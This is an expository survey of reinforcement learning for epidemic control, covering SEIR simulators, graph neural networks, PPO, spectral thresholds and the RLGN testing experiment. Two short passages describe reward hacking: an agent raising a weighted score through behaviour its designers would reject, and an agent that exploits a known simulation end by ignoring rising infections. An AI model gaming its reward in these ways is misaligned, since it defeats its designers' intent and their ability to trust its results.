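# Epidemic Control on Large Contact Networks as a Test of Reinforcement Learning

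## What the agent is asked to do, and why epidemics are used to test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In epidemic control, the agent plays the role of a public health authority in a simulated outbreak. It chooses whom to test or quarantine, or which schools and businesses to close, and it loses reward as infections or economic costs rise. Most of the research dates from the COVID-19 pandemic or later, and almost all of it is done in simulation. Some researchers want to improve public health decisions, while others are interested mainly in the learning algorithms and use epidemics as a hard problem to test them on.

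### One infection among five people

A contact network is a graph whose nodes are people and whose edges are contacts that can transmit an infection. Take a network of five. Ana meets Ben every day, Ben also meets Cara, and Cara also meets Dan and Eve. (In a temporal network the edges change over time; here they stay fixed to keep the arithmetic short.)

The SEIR model puts each person in one of four conditions: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet able to infect others), infectious, or removed. "Removed" usually means recovered or dead, but *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (Meirom, Maron and colleagues, 2021) uses it for people quarantined after a positive test. The example uses the word in the same way.

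Suppose an infectious person has a 1/2 chance of infecting each susceptible person they meet on a given day. Anyone infected is exposed the next day and infectious from the day after. Ana is infectious on day 1 and infects Ben. Ben is exposed on day 2 and infectious on day 3, when he infects Cara. Cara becomes infectious on day 5 and may infect her two remaining contacts, Dan and Eve, that day. A person with several infectious contacts stays healthy only if none of them transmits the virus, so the chance of staying healthy for a day is the product of (1 − p) over those contacts, where p is the probability of transmission from each contact. With two infectious contacts, that chance is 1/4.

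Epidemiologists use R0 to summarise how fast a disease spreads. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. At an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, and to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, as long as susceptible people remain plentiful. If R0 is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

An agent may now test one person each morning, before the day's meetings. The test detects exposed people as well as infectious ones, and only people who test positive are quarantined. Nobody notices the outbreak until the morning of day 5, when Ana falls ill and stays at home. The agent has only the record of who met whom and the news that Ana is ill. Ben has met Ana on four days, so the chance that he has caught the virus is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16. Cara's chance, summed over the days on which Ben could have caught the virus and passed it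 on to her, is 1/2.

Ben is much more likely to be a carrier than Cara, but it is better to test Cara first. Suppose the agent tests Ben on day 5 and Cara on day 6. Cara has a 1/4 chance of already being infectious on day 5, and if she is, she infects Dan and Eve with probability 1/2 each, so this order leads to 0.25 further infections on average. Suppose instead that the agent tests Cara on day 5, Ben on day 6 and, if Cara's first test was negative, Cara again on day 7. Dan and Eve are then safe, and the only possible further infection is Cara's own on day 5, which has probability 3/16, or about 0.19. A rule that always tests the most likely carrier therefore leads to slightly more infections here.

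In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* in this example is every person's true status (susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed), so five people have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. The *observation* is what the agent sees, here the contacts and the test results. The *action* is the choice of whom to test. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, such as the negative of the number of people infected so far. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed.

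Because the observation doesn't reveal the full state, researchers call the problem a partially observed Markov decision process. "Markov" means that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and action, plus chance. The probabilities of 15/16 for Ben and 1/2 for Cara are part of a belief state, which lists each person's probability of infection. *Active Screening for Recurrent Diseases* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives its agent an approximate list of this kind in place of the hidden state.

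The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Meirom and colleagues use 0.99, as do Mai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) in *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, who plan a year in weekly steps and want costs near its end to matter. At 0.99, a cost in the last week carries about 60% as much weight as the same cost in the first. At 0.9, it would carry less than 0.5%, and an agent could put off a large outbreak until late in the year with almost no reduction in its discounted sum.

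### What PPO and a graph neural network do

A policy for five people can be worked out with pencil and paper, but for thousands, researchers represent the policy by a neural network and train it on many simulated epidemics, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy network assigns a probability to each action. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. PPO runs the current policy on a batch of simulated outbreaks and compares the resulting rewards with the critic's predictions. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. Once an action's probability has moved a set proportion away from its old value, moving it further brings no additional gain. This keeps a few lucky epidemics from drastically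 changing a policy that works.

The main alternative, Q-learning, estimates a value for every possible action. Meirom and colleagues rejected it because each action is a set of people to test, and even a small network has too many sets to value one by one. Their agent instead scores each person and tests those with the highest scores.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes the scores. It starts with a short list of numbers for each person, such as past test results and number of contacts. Each layer combines a person's numbers with those of their neighbours, which *DeepTrace* (2022), a study of contact tracing, describes as passing messages along the edges. In the five-person network, Ben's numbers reflect Ana's illness after one layer, Cara's after two, and Dan's and Eve's after three. Ou and colleagues point out that this resembles the way the infection travels. Meirom and colleagues observe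 that the match is not exact, because a virus moves one contact at a time, while a single test result can immediately change the estimated risk of people several contacts away. They therefore use one GNN for the spread of the disease and a deeper one for the spread of information. A GNN applies the same learned formula to every person's numbers, so one trained on a small network can also run on a much larger one.

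### Three kinds of simulator

A simulator that follows individuals can represent a decision about Cara. Meirom and colleagues use contact networks with from 1,000 to more than 100,000 people. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, instead give each of 1,000 simulated people a daily schedule of home, work, school and shops, and contacts arise when people are in the same place at the same hour. This has an advantage over a fixed network because contacts change when the government closes a location. Epidemiologists call such programs agent-based models, where the "agents" are the simulated people, not the learning system.

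A simulator of linked districts represents geography but doesn't track individuals. Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, divide Great Britain into 379 districts. For each district, the program stores only how many people in each of four age groups are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. Infection spreads between districts according to census data on commuting. The agent opens or closes a district's schools for a week at a time, with a fixed limit on the number of closures. Closing schools replaces term-time contact rates with school-holiday rates, both taken from a British survey. The program simulates about two epidemics a second on a laptop, which matters because the agent needs a great many epidemics to learn from.

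The simplest simulators treat everyone as one population that mixes freely. The SEIR model then shrinks to four equations for the numbers S, E, I and R in a population of N:

dS/dt = −φS, dE/dt = φS − ζE, dI/dt = ζE − ρI, dR/dt = ρI, with φ = βM·I/N.

Here M is the number of contacts a person has per day, β the chance that a contact with an infectious person transmits the virus, and I/N the share of people who are infectious. The average person spends 1/ζ days exposed and 1/ρ days infectious, so R0 equals βM/ρ. A restriction lowers β or M. *EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020) uses an extended version of the model fitted to the Paris region, in which the agent decides each week whether to impose a lockdown. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of the English epidemic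 to intensive-care data, and its agent weighs the load on intensive-care units against the social and economic harm from restrictions.

These equations don't represent individuals such as Cara, so an agent trained on them can learn when to impose a restriction but not whom to test. However, they take little compute to run. Mai and colleagues chose a single-population model because models that follow individuals are hard to scale up and are often limited to a million people.

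### Why researchers use epidemics as a test

Papers on contact networks stress the number of possible actions more than any other difficulty. There are "n choose k" ways to choose k people out of n, so an agent choosing 10 people out of 1,000 to test in one day has about 2.6 × 10²³ options. The count grows even faster if the agent must assign a measure to everyone. *Reinforced Contact Tracing and Epidemic Intervention* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2021) simulates a city of 10,000 people with four possible measures for each, from no intervention to complete isolation. That makes 4¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ combinations a day, a number with more than 6,000 digits. The count is also large when rules apply to a whole population. Mai and colleagues consider three measures that are each either on or off, decided weekly for a year, which gives 8⁵² plans, or roughly 10⁴⁷. An agent can try only a tiny fraction of the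 possibilities in any of these cases, so it has to generalize from the few it tries.

Infections are also hidden. In Feng and colleagues' city, the authority cannot tell healthy people from symptomless carriers of the virus, which is the distinction it most needs to make. Testing therefore lets the authority both remove a carrier and learn about everyone connected to that person.

The effects of control measures arrive late and grow over time. Kompella and colleagues call pandemic response "fundamentally a sequential decision-making problem", because today's measures determine what the authority will face later. An agent can exploit this delay unintentionally. Colas and colleagues note that a simulation has to stop at some point, even though a real epidemic has no fixed end, so an agent that can tell when the last week is near has no reason to respond to rising infections. They therefore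 withhold the date from the agent and give it no signal that the run is over.

Finally, the goals conflict, because closing everything would stop most diseases but ruin the economy. Feng and colleagues combine both harms in one formula, exp(I/θ_I) + exp(Q/θ_Q), where I is the total number of infections, Q is a weighted total of the time people spend in hospital or under restriction, and the two θs are the levels that hospitals and the economy can bear. Each term is about 2.7 at its threshold and about 20 at three times the threshold, so a policy scores badly if it sacrifices one goal entirely to the other. Colas and colleagues also allow for keeping the goals separate and computing a Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative does at least as well on every cost and better on at least one.

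The same mathematics describes other things that spread, such as computer viruses, cascading power failures and fake news, which Meirom and colleagues list as examples. They tested their method on advertising in social networks as well as on disease. They also explain that an epidemic should separate good methods from mediocre ones when the network is neither sparse nor very dense. In a sparse network almost any sensible method cuts the chains of infection, while in a very dense one no person is critical because too many other paths exist. In their simulations, the learned policy had its clear advantage at R0 values from 2.0 to 2.9.

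Few simulators contain all of these difficulties at once. The agents built by Libin, Colas and Mai and their respective colleagues receive the true numbers of infected people directly from the model, including, for Colas and colleagues, infections that no test has found. An agent's success in these simulators does not show that it can cope with partial observability. Kompella and colleagues come closer, with a policy that receives only hospital numbers and summaries of error-prone tests, although the critic uses the true figures during training.

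### Why an epidemic may be a poor test

The researchers simulate the epidemic themselves. A 2020 review, *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast and Control Covid-19 Pandemic*, calls a realistic simulator crucial for finding the best policy, but realism is hard to achieve. Kompella and colleagues acknowledge that many of their parameters are poorly known, including how fast the virus spreads in grocery shops and how much masks help. They treat these as free values to adjust until the simulator matches past data. Mai and colleagues take the rates of infection and recovery as given. Libin and colleagues checked their model more than most. It reproduced the two peaks of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Britain after they scaled the model's infections down to a quarter to allow for unrecorded cases. That match is good evidence about how influenza spread in 2009, but weaker evidence about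 what would have happened under an untried schedule of school closures.

Researchers also construct the reward. Kompella and colleagues assign an economic cost to each of five stages of restriction using a formula they call "arbitrary", and they add that policymakers would have to supply real costs. Liu, Liu and Liu (2026) warn in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, a survey of 19 studies, that adding health and economic harms into one weighted sum can hide reasonable compromises, especially when the weights are badly chosen. In one of the surveyed studies, Khadilkar and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for a day of lockdown in one region, 1.0 for an infection and 2.5 for a death. An agent trained on such a score may also raise it through behaviour its designers would reject, which is known as reward hacking.

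Another objection is that the simpler models may not need a learning agent. *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models* (2025) reports that freely available optimisation software finds good strategies for SEIR-type models efficiently and with little extra programming. Where such software works, comparing an agent with the optimiser would be a fairer test than comparing it with a hand-written lockdown schedule, which is easy to beat. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that learning works better in epidemic control as a component within simulation and optimisation than on its own. Neither point applies to the contact-network version with hidden infections, where there are far more possible actions and the state is unknown.

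An expected difficulty may also not appear in a particular simulator. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (2025) trains an agent to learn how one person should behave during an outbreak. Versions that could see only their surroundings did better than one that could see everything. The proposed explanation is that the complete view gave the learning algorithm too many inputs. If so, the comparison measured the algorithm's trouble with large inputs more than the value of information.

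Lastly, researchers have not agreed on an environment or a score. Liu and colleagues found that most studies build a simulator to suit their own question, which makes results hard to compare. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) make the same complaint in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*. Six of the studies above show how much the tasks differ.

| Study | Simulated population | What the agent chooses | What counts against it |
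|---|---|---|---|
| Meirom and colleagues | Contact networks of 1,000 to over 100,000 people | Whom to test at each step | People infected |
| Feng and colleagues | 10,000 people moving between city areas | A daily measure for each person | Infections; time in hospital or under restriction |
| Kompella and colleagues | 1,000 people with daily schedules | Stricter, looser or unchanged restrictions | Critical cases beyond hospital capacity; strict or often-changed restrictions |
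| Libin and colleagues | 379 linked districts | Schools open or closed each week | New infections |
| Colas and colleagues | One population of 12.3 million | Lockdown on or off each week | Deaths; lost economic output |
| Mai and colleagues | One population of 2 million | The extent of up to four measures each week | Costs of illness and of the measures |

Some researchers have tried to set a common standard. Colas and colleagues published their simulator as a toolbox with a standard interface, so that others could plug in their own models, cost functions and algorithms. Mai and colleagues offer a benchmark of six environments. Feng and colleagues took most of their simulator from the PAPW Challenge, a 2020 competition. They could therefore compare their agent with the winning entries, although they added a rule that sends everyone with symptoms to hospital.

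Results from Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a shared simulator would not settle which algorithm is best. They ran eight variants of two algorithms on the same simulated community of 1,000 people and ranked them by a combination of five measures. When 80% of the people could have an effective mask, the variant that came first overall was only fourth on average reward during training, the measure researchers use most often. The supply of masks mattered even more. When only 10% could have one, the two variants that had finished last took first and second place. The combined ranking is also open to dispute, since two of its five measures record how many different situations an algorithm encountered in training, which a health authority would have little reason to care about.

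## What theory proves about containing an epidemic with limited resources

Simulations can compare control methods, but only a mathematical proof can show that no method would do better, and such proofs are limited to simpler epidemics. Many of them concern the SIS model, in which people are susceptible or infectious and become susceptible again as soon as they recover. The infection therefore never runs out of people to infect, and the main question is how long it lasts.

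### When an infection dies out by itself

Suppose an infectious person infects each susceptible contact at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ. Whether the infection is sure to die out quickly depends on the ratio β/δ and on the largest eigenvalue, λ1, of the contact network. Suppose we give each person a number and then replace every number with the sum of the numbers of that person's contacts. If this multiplies every number by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. If all the numbers are positive and the network is connected, it is the largest one.

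In a star, 100 people (the leaves) each have a single contact, the hub. If the hub has the number 10 and each leaf has the number 1, the hub's contacts add up to 100 and each leaf's only contact has 10. Both sums are ten times the person's own number, so λ1 is 10. In a ring, everyone has two contacts. If everyone has the number 1, every sum is 2, so λ1 is 2.

A person's probability of being infectious rises at a rate of at most β times the sum of their contacts' probabilities, and falls at a rate of δ times their own. If the probabilities are in the same proportions as the numbers above, that sum is λ1 times the person's own probability. All the probabilities then grow at a rate of at most βλ1 − δ, and no other starting probabilities lead to faster long-run growth. The infection therefore fades if β/δ is below the threshold 1/λ1. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley studied this condition for computer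 worms as well as diseases in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005). According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), they proved that below the threshold an infection among N people lasts on average at most (log N + 1)/(δ − βλ1).

The threshold is 0.1 for the star and 0.5 for the ring, although the average person has about two contacts in both. If an infection has a ratio of 0.2 and lasts ten days per person, the average time to extinction in a ring of 101 people is at most 94 days. In the star, the ratio is twice the threshold, so the bound does not apply. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that λ1 cannot exceed the best-connected person's number of contacts, which fits the intuition that hubs make an epidemic easier to sustain.

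A ratio above 1/λ1 does not prove that the infection will persist. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that the true threshold is at least 1/λ1, and that the two are equal in approximate "mean-field" calculations, which treat the states of neighbouring people as independent. In *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (2016), Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi tightened the condition by also tracking pairs of people, and named the star network as a case where 1/λ1 is too low. At some higher ratio, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of people. The survey *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015) listed as an open question whether a ratio below 1/λ1 is necessary for fast extinction on general networks.

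Most contact-network experiments with learning agents use diseases that people catch only once. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, proved a similar result for these diseases. If β/δ is below 1/λ1 and few people are infected at the start, few will ever be infected. They also proved that outbreaks above the threshold are large on average for some families of random networks, including some where a few people have very many contacts.

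These theorems assume a fixed network, constant rates and no authority that reacts to the outbreak. They still suggest removing the people whose absence lowers λ1 the most. Quarantining the hub of the star reduces λ1 from 10 to 0, while quarantining one person in the ring leaves it just below 2. Dong, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Spread Control Method on Unknown Networks Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods of this kind with a rule that also uses each person's estimated probability of infection. Their rule scores each person by adding the chance that the person is about to catch the disease to the number of contacts whom only that person is expected to infect in the next step, then removes the person with the highest score. In simulations on 200 networks of 100 people, it reduced the share of people ever infected by at least 17% compared with the other methods,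 probably because λ1 depends only on the network and not on where the infection is.

### Where to use a single test

Meirom and colleagues give an example in which the best choice depends on both the likely location of the infection and the network. Hub 1, which has m1 leaves, is in contact with hub 2, which has m2. Hub 1 is thought to be infected, and at step 0 it has one chance to infect hub 2, with probability p. From step 1 on, every contact transmits the infection with certainty. The agent knows all this and may test one person at step 1. Anyone who tests positive goes into quarantine, while a negative test changes nothing. The next test, at step 3, comes too late to help.

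Testing makes a difference only if hub 1 is infected. Suppose it is, and the agent tests it. The test is positive and hub 1's leaves are safe, but with probability p hub 2 is already infected and infects all m2 of its leaves. The expected number of infected leaves is therefore p·m2.

Suppose instead that the agent tests hub 2. Hub 1 stays in the network and infects its m1 leaves. With probability p, hub 2 is already infected, and the test detects this and saves its leaves. Otherwise, hub 2 is healthy and tests negative, then catches the infection from hub 1 at step 2 and infects its own m2 leaves at step 3. The expected number of infected leaves is m1 + (1 − p)·m2.

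Testing hub 2 is at least as good when m1 + (1 − p)·m2 ≤ p·m2, which simplifies to 2p ≥ 1 + m1/m2. With m1 = 10, m2 = 100 and p = 0.8, testing hub 1 leads to 80 infected leaves on average, and testing hub 2 leads to 30. Counting the hubs too would change the difference by less than one infection.

Always testing the most likely carrier was slightly worse than the alternative in the five-person network. It is much worse here, because it means testing hub 1. An agent that always tests the person with the most contacts would choose hub 2, which is right in this case but wrong when p is below 0.55. At p = 0.2, for example, testing hub 2 leads to 90 infected leaves, while testing hub 1 leads to 20. The formula gives the best choice for two hubs and one useful test, but nobody has such a formula for a network of thousands of people with new tests every day.

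### Why choosing the best people is hard

When an authority can act on several people, the value of choosing one person depends on who else it chooses. Meirom and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos on a related problem, influence maximization, in which an advertiser picks a fixed number of people to start a trend and wants it to spread as far as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

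The firefighter problem is closer to epidemic control. A fire starts at one node. At each step a firefighter protects one node, like vaccinating one person a day, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour. Finding the plan that saves the most nodes is NP-hard even on trees, which are networks without loops.

The obvious rule of protecting whoever would save the most people that day can fail. In a small example, an authority can protect one person a day, and an infected person has two contacts, Ada and Bo. Ada's only other contact is Cy, who has nine further contacts. Bo has nine further contacts of his own. Protecting Ada on the first day saves 11 people, but Bo then falls ill, and the authority can save only one of his nine contacts on the second day, for a total of 12. Protecting Bo first saves 10 people. Ada then falls ill, but protecting Cy on the second day saves another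 10, for a total of 20. Protecting Bo first is better because the authority can still save Cy's whole group a day later.

Neither result exactly matches the testing problem. Influence maximization is about helping something spread. In the firefighter problem, the firefighter knows where the fire is and may protect healthy nodes, whereas Meirom and colleagues' agent can quarantine only people who test positive. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so a fast method might still do well on most realistic networks. Researchers have to check by simulation whether a given method does.

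In practice, researchers simplify the choice by giving up the guarantee of finding the best set of people. Meirom and colleagues report that simulating the consequences of each possible decision works on networks of about 1,000 people but not on much larger ones. Scoring people separately is fast, but it can waste tests on people whose infections overlap, which is one reason Meirom and colleagues use a GNN. Dong and colleagues' agent picks people one at a time, so in a network of 100 people it compares at most 100 options for each pick.

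Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that the authority knows the network. At each step, their agent either investigates some people's contacts or quarantines people. When it could investigate only a few people at a time, it learned to stop investigating and quarantined people at random. When it could investigate 15 people or quarantine one per step, it did better than methods that had the complete network from the start.

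### How much treatment a network requires

Other work studies how much treatment is enough, however it is allocated. *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2014) considers an SIS epidemic in which people recover only through treatment. The authority always knows who is infected and can divide a total curing rate r freely among them. The paper sets the unit of time so that the infection crosses each contact between an infected and a healthy person at a rate of 1. The number of such contacts, called the cut, is therefore the rate at which new infections occur.

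If everyone is infected and the authority cures people one by one, with no new infections in between, the highest value the cut reaches depends on the order. The network's *CutWidth*, W, is the lowest that any order can keep this peak. In the five-person network of Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve, curing Cara first raises the cut to 3, because she has three infected contacts. Curing the five in alphabetical order keeps it at 2 or below, and no order does better, so W is 2. A line of people has a CutWidth of 1, the ring has 2, and a square grid of n people has about √n. The star with 100 leaves has a CutWidth of 50, because the best plan is to cure half the leaves, then the hub, then the rest.

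Drakopoulos and colleagues turn this idea into a rule called CURE. The authority waits until the cut is at most r/8, works out the best order for curing the people infected at that point, and spends its whole budget on one person at a time in that order. If anyone outside the plan becomes infected, it treats the new cases first and then returns to the plan. If there are too many new cases, it starts again.

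If the curing rate r is at least 4W and at least 16Δ·log₂ n, where Δ is the largest number of contacts anyone has, the rule's expected time to extinction is provably at most 26n/r for large enough n. No rule can do better than n/r if everyone is infected at the start. On a grid of a million people, W is about 1,000, so a curing rate of 4,000 is enough. The expected time to extinction is then at most 6,500 units, and no rule could bring it below 250.

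The second condition makes the guarantee weak for networks with hubs. In the star of 101 people, Δ is 100 and the required rate is more than 10,000. CURE also requires a great deal of computation, because finding the best order is a hard problem. Drakopoulos and colleagues leave open whether an approximate order would work nearly as well.

On some networks, no method can eliminate an epidemic quickly with a small budget. *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?* (Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, 2015) considers networks in which each person has at most a fixed number of contacts but the CutWidth grows in proportion to n. If everyone is infected at the start and the curing rate is below a certain fraction of n, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with n under every rule. This is because the outbreak, before dying out, must pass through a long period in which new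 infections tend to occur much faster than cures. The probability that cures happen to outpace infections for long enough to get through it shrinks exponentially with n. *A lower bound on the performance of dynamic curing policies for epidemics* (2015), by the same authors, proves a similar limit for networks whose CutWidth is close to the largest possible.

Drakopoulos and colleagues call the change from fast to exponentially slow extinction "fairly sharp", but they are referring to how the required budget grows with n. The constants in their two theorems are far apart. For a million people with at most ten contacts each and a CutWidth of 500,000, the first theorem guarantees fast extinction at a curing rate of two million, while the second theorem's proof of slow extinction requires a rate below 625. Neither theorem covers the budgets in between.

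### The cost of imperfect tests

CURE depends on knowing at once who has become infected. *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics* (Hoffmann and Caramanis, 2017) removes that assumption. In its model, everyone continually gives off alerts, and infected people do so somewhat more often than healthy ones. The longer the authority watches a person, the more certain it becomes about whether they are infected, but an infected person can infect others in the meantime.

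With perfect information, a budget larger than the CutWidth is enough to clear any network in an expected time proportional to its size. Hoffmann and Caramanis study what happens when the authority instead needs one unit of time to learn a person's status with 99% accuracy. They use a complete binary tree, in which each person above the last level is linked to two people in the level below, and whose CutWidth is less than log N. They prove that no budget that is a fixed multiple of the CutWidth is enough to clear this tree in polynomial expected time, even with unlimited computing power.

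In Hoffmann and Caramanis's proof, the difficulty comes near the end, when few infected people remain. If all of them were far from the top of the tree, they would be spread over so many branches that the cut would be too large for the budget. At least one must therefore be near the top, and from there the infection can enter more healthy branches than the authority can guard. By the time the authority can tell from the alerts which branch is affected, new infections there occur faster than its budget allows it to cure them.

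The theorem describes the limit as the tree grows indefinitely, and the effect increases very slowly with the tree's size. At a budget proportional to the CutWidth, the information required grows like the square root of log(log N), which is about 1.6 for a million people and 1.7 for a billion. The proof therefore shows that the CutWidth is the wrong measure of the required budget when tests are imperfect, but not that a 99% accurate test would fail in a city.

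Hoffmann and Caramanis also prove that an authority with no information can clear the tree in linear expected time if its budget is of order e^(4/c)·N^c, where c can be any positive number. This result too applies mainly to enormous networks. For c = 1/2, the expression is about 3,000·√N, which is larger than N for populations below about nine million.

Allocating tests is harder than the problem in this model because Meirom and colleagues' agent learns only about the people it tests, while Hoffmann and Caramanis's authority receives alerts from everyone. It is easier because people who test positive in Meirom and colleagues' simulations stay out of the network for the rest of the run, and nobody is infected twice, so the outbreak cannot keep returning to the same people. The agent also aims to reduce the number of people infected, not the time to extinction. Theorems about extinction times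 therefore don't set a limit on its score.

### The cost of acting a week late

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, study when and how strongly to restrict a whole population to keep the peak number of simultaneous infections as low as possible, if the restriction can last only a limited time. They assume that everyone mixes freely, that people become immune after infection, and that the authority can reduce transmission by any amount at any moment.

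There is provably a single best plan. The authority first lets the epidemic grow. It then holds the number of infectious people steady by reducing transmission until each case leads to exactly one more. For example, if R0 is 3 and 80% of people are still susceptible, transmission has to fall to about 42% of its normal level. In the last part of the allowed period, the authority stops transmission altogether. If that period is short enough, the best plan is to stop transmission throughout.

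Waiting at first helps because people who recover are immune and cannot contribute to a later wave. Under the best plan, infections peak twice at the same level, once during the restriction and once after it. Morris and colleagues conclude that if there is no second peak, the authority acted too late.

With an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days, about 30% of the population would be infectious at the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic. The best 28-day plan reduces the peak to less than 15%. A restriction of constant strength does almost as well if its start and strictness are well chosen, and a complete 28-day shutdown keeps the peak well below 20%.

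Starting any of these plans a week late removes most of the benefit, and the complete shutdown then hardly lowers the peak. Early in such an epidemic, the number of infectious people grows about 2.7-fold in a week, and the best starting date falls within this period of rapid growth. Starting a week early leads to a large second wave, but that wave is smaller and comes later than the peak after a late start, which leaves time to prepare. Morris and colleagues found that a weak measure kept in place throughout, reducing R0 by 25%, makes a mistimed late start less harmful but adds little when the timing is perfect.

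The result applies most directly to a plan with a fixed starting date. Morris and colleagues note that an authority able to see the true state of the epidemic could correct for a late start by choosing the best plan from that point on. The agents in the studies by Colas and colleagues and by Mai and colleagues are in roughly this position, since they receive the true number of infections. The proof also leaves out contact networks and chance, and it measures the burden of a restriction only by its length.

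Morris and colleagues recommend acting early and strongly when in doubt. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with simulations. In them, vaccination and the removal of contacts were both worth more when the epidemic's parameters were uncertain than when they were known. One vaccination was worth 4% to 10% of the cost of an infection, and the removal of one contact was worth at most 0.25%.

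## Choosing whom to test: the 2021 graph-network experiment

Because researchers have no formula for allocating tests in a large network, they train an agent on simulated outbreaks and measure how well it does. In *How to Stop Epidemics*, Meirom, Maron and colleagues (2020) described one of the first such agents, RLGN. They published a revised version of the paper at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. RLGN kept more people healthy than a neural network trained to predict who was infected, even though that network found more of the infected people.

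Each simulated outbreak starts with a few random infections and spreads unnoticed for at least four days. The authority then learns the identities of some infected people. For the next 25 days, the agent tests a fixed number of people, k, each day. The tests are never wrong and otherwise work as in the five-person example.

The agent may not isolate anyone without a positive test, however dangerous that person's position in the network. Meirom and colleagues justify this rule with the example of a bus driver who meets many passengers. Quarantining her as a precaution would either achieve nothing, because another driver would take over and meet the same passengers, or cause other harm, because the bus would stop running.

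### How RLGN scores each person

RLGN starts each day with a list of numbers for every person. Some describe the person's position in the network, such as the number of contacts and the *betweenness*, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through this person. Others record whether the person was untested, positive or negative the day before, and whether they have ever tested positive. The list also includes random numbers, which help a GNN tell apart people whose surroundings look the same. For every past contact, RLGN also receives the date and the probability that the contact would transmit the virus.

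The GNN for the spread of the disease has a single layer and looks only at the current day's contacts. For a person v, it computes

e_v = Σ p_uv · M(ζ_v, ζ_u),

where the sum runs over everyone v met that day, p_uv is the probability of transmission between u and v, ζ is a person's list of numbers, and M is a small neural network. A contact with a transmission probability of 0.5 therefore counts five times as much as one of 0.1. Meirom and colleagues multiply by the probability directly, instead of giving it to the network as one more input, because this copies the way infection works and speeds up learning.

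The GNN for the spread of information uses all contacts from the past seven days. Suppose Ben met Cara on Monday, Cara met Dan on Wednesday, and Dan tests positive on Friday. Cara may have infected Dan, and Ben may have infected Cara, so Ben's risk goes up, although he has never met Dan and hasn't seen Cara since Monday. Unlike the first GNN, this one can account for Ben's higher risk, because it labels each contact with its age in days and its transmission probability, and its two layers let a test result affect people two contacts away on the same day. Meirom and colleagues found that a third layer improved the results slightly but made training much slower.

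RLGN also needs a memory, since the daily list shows only the previous day's negative results. It therefore keeps a *hidden state* of 64 numbers for each person. Every day, another network updates this state using its old value, the person's inputs and the outputs of both GNNs. A final network then computes a single score for the person from the old and new hidden states and the inputs.

A GNN adds up numbers from all of a person's contacts, so a person with very many contacts, a hub, gets large numbers. These enlarge the neighbours' numbers, which enlarge the hub's again the next day. Meirom and colleagues prevent this growth by rescaling each person's hidden state to a fixed length after every update. With rescaling, the agent contained 93% of outbreaks after 500 rounds of training. The slowest alternative they report took 1,210 rounds and reached 84%.

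### How the scores become tests

During training, the agent has to choose partly at random, because it can learn the value of testing someone only by sometimes testing them. Most reinforcement-learning programs convert scores to probabilities with the *softmax* formula, which makes each probability proportional to e^x, where x is the score. If three people have scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax selects them with probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. A moderate difference in scores leaves the lowest-scoring people almost no chance of being selected. Softmax also concentrates learning on the highest score, although the agent has k tests to allocate.

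RLGN instead subtracts the lowest score from every score and adds a constant ε:

probability of choosing i = x′_i / Σ x′_j, where x′_i = x_i − min(x) + ε.

The same three people have probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14% with ε = 1, and 38%, 32% and 29% with ε = 10. An untrained network produces scores between about −1 and 1, so a large ε makes the first choices almost uniformly random, and the choices become more selective as the scores move apart. The agent draws one person, removes them from the list, recalculates the probabilities and repeats this until it has k people, so nobody is tested twice on the same day. After training, RLGN tests the k people with the highest scores instead of drawing at random.

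On networks of 200 people, only one of three training runs with softmax finished without numerical failure, and that run did not produce a useful policy. The runs with the new formula were stable, and by the end of training their policies contained more than 75% of outbreaks.

PPO then updates the networks. Its critic is designed much like the scoring network but has different weights. It takes the largest value of each number across all people and uses these maximums to make one prediction for the whole outbreak. Meirom and colleagues preferred PPO partly because many similar algorithms limit their updates with a quantity that requires a sum over every possible set of k people. The team also tried A2C, another common algorithm, which did worse.

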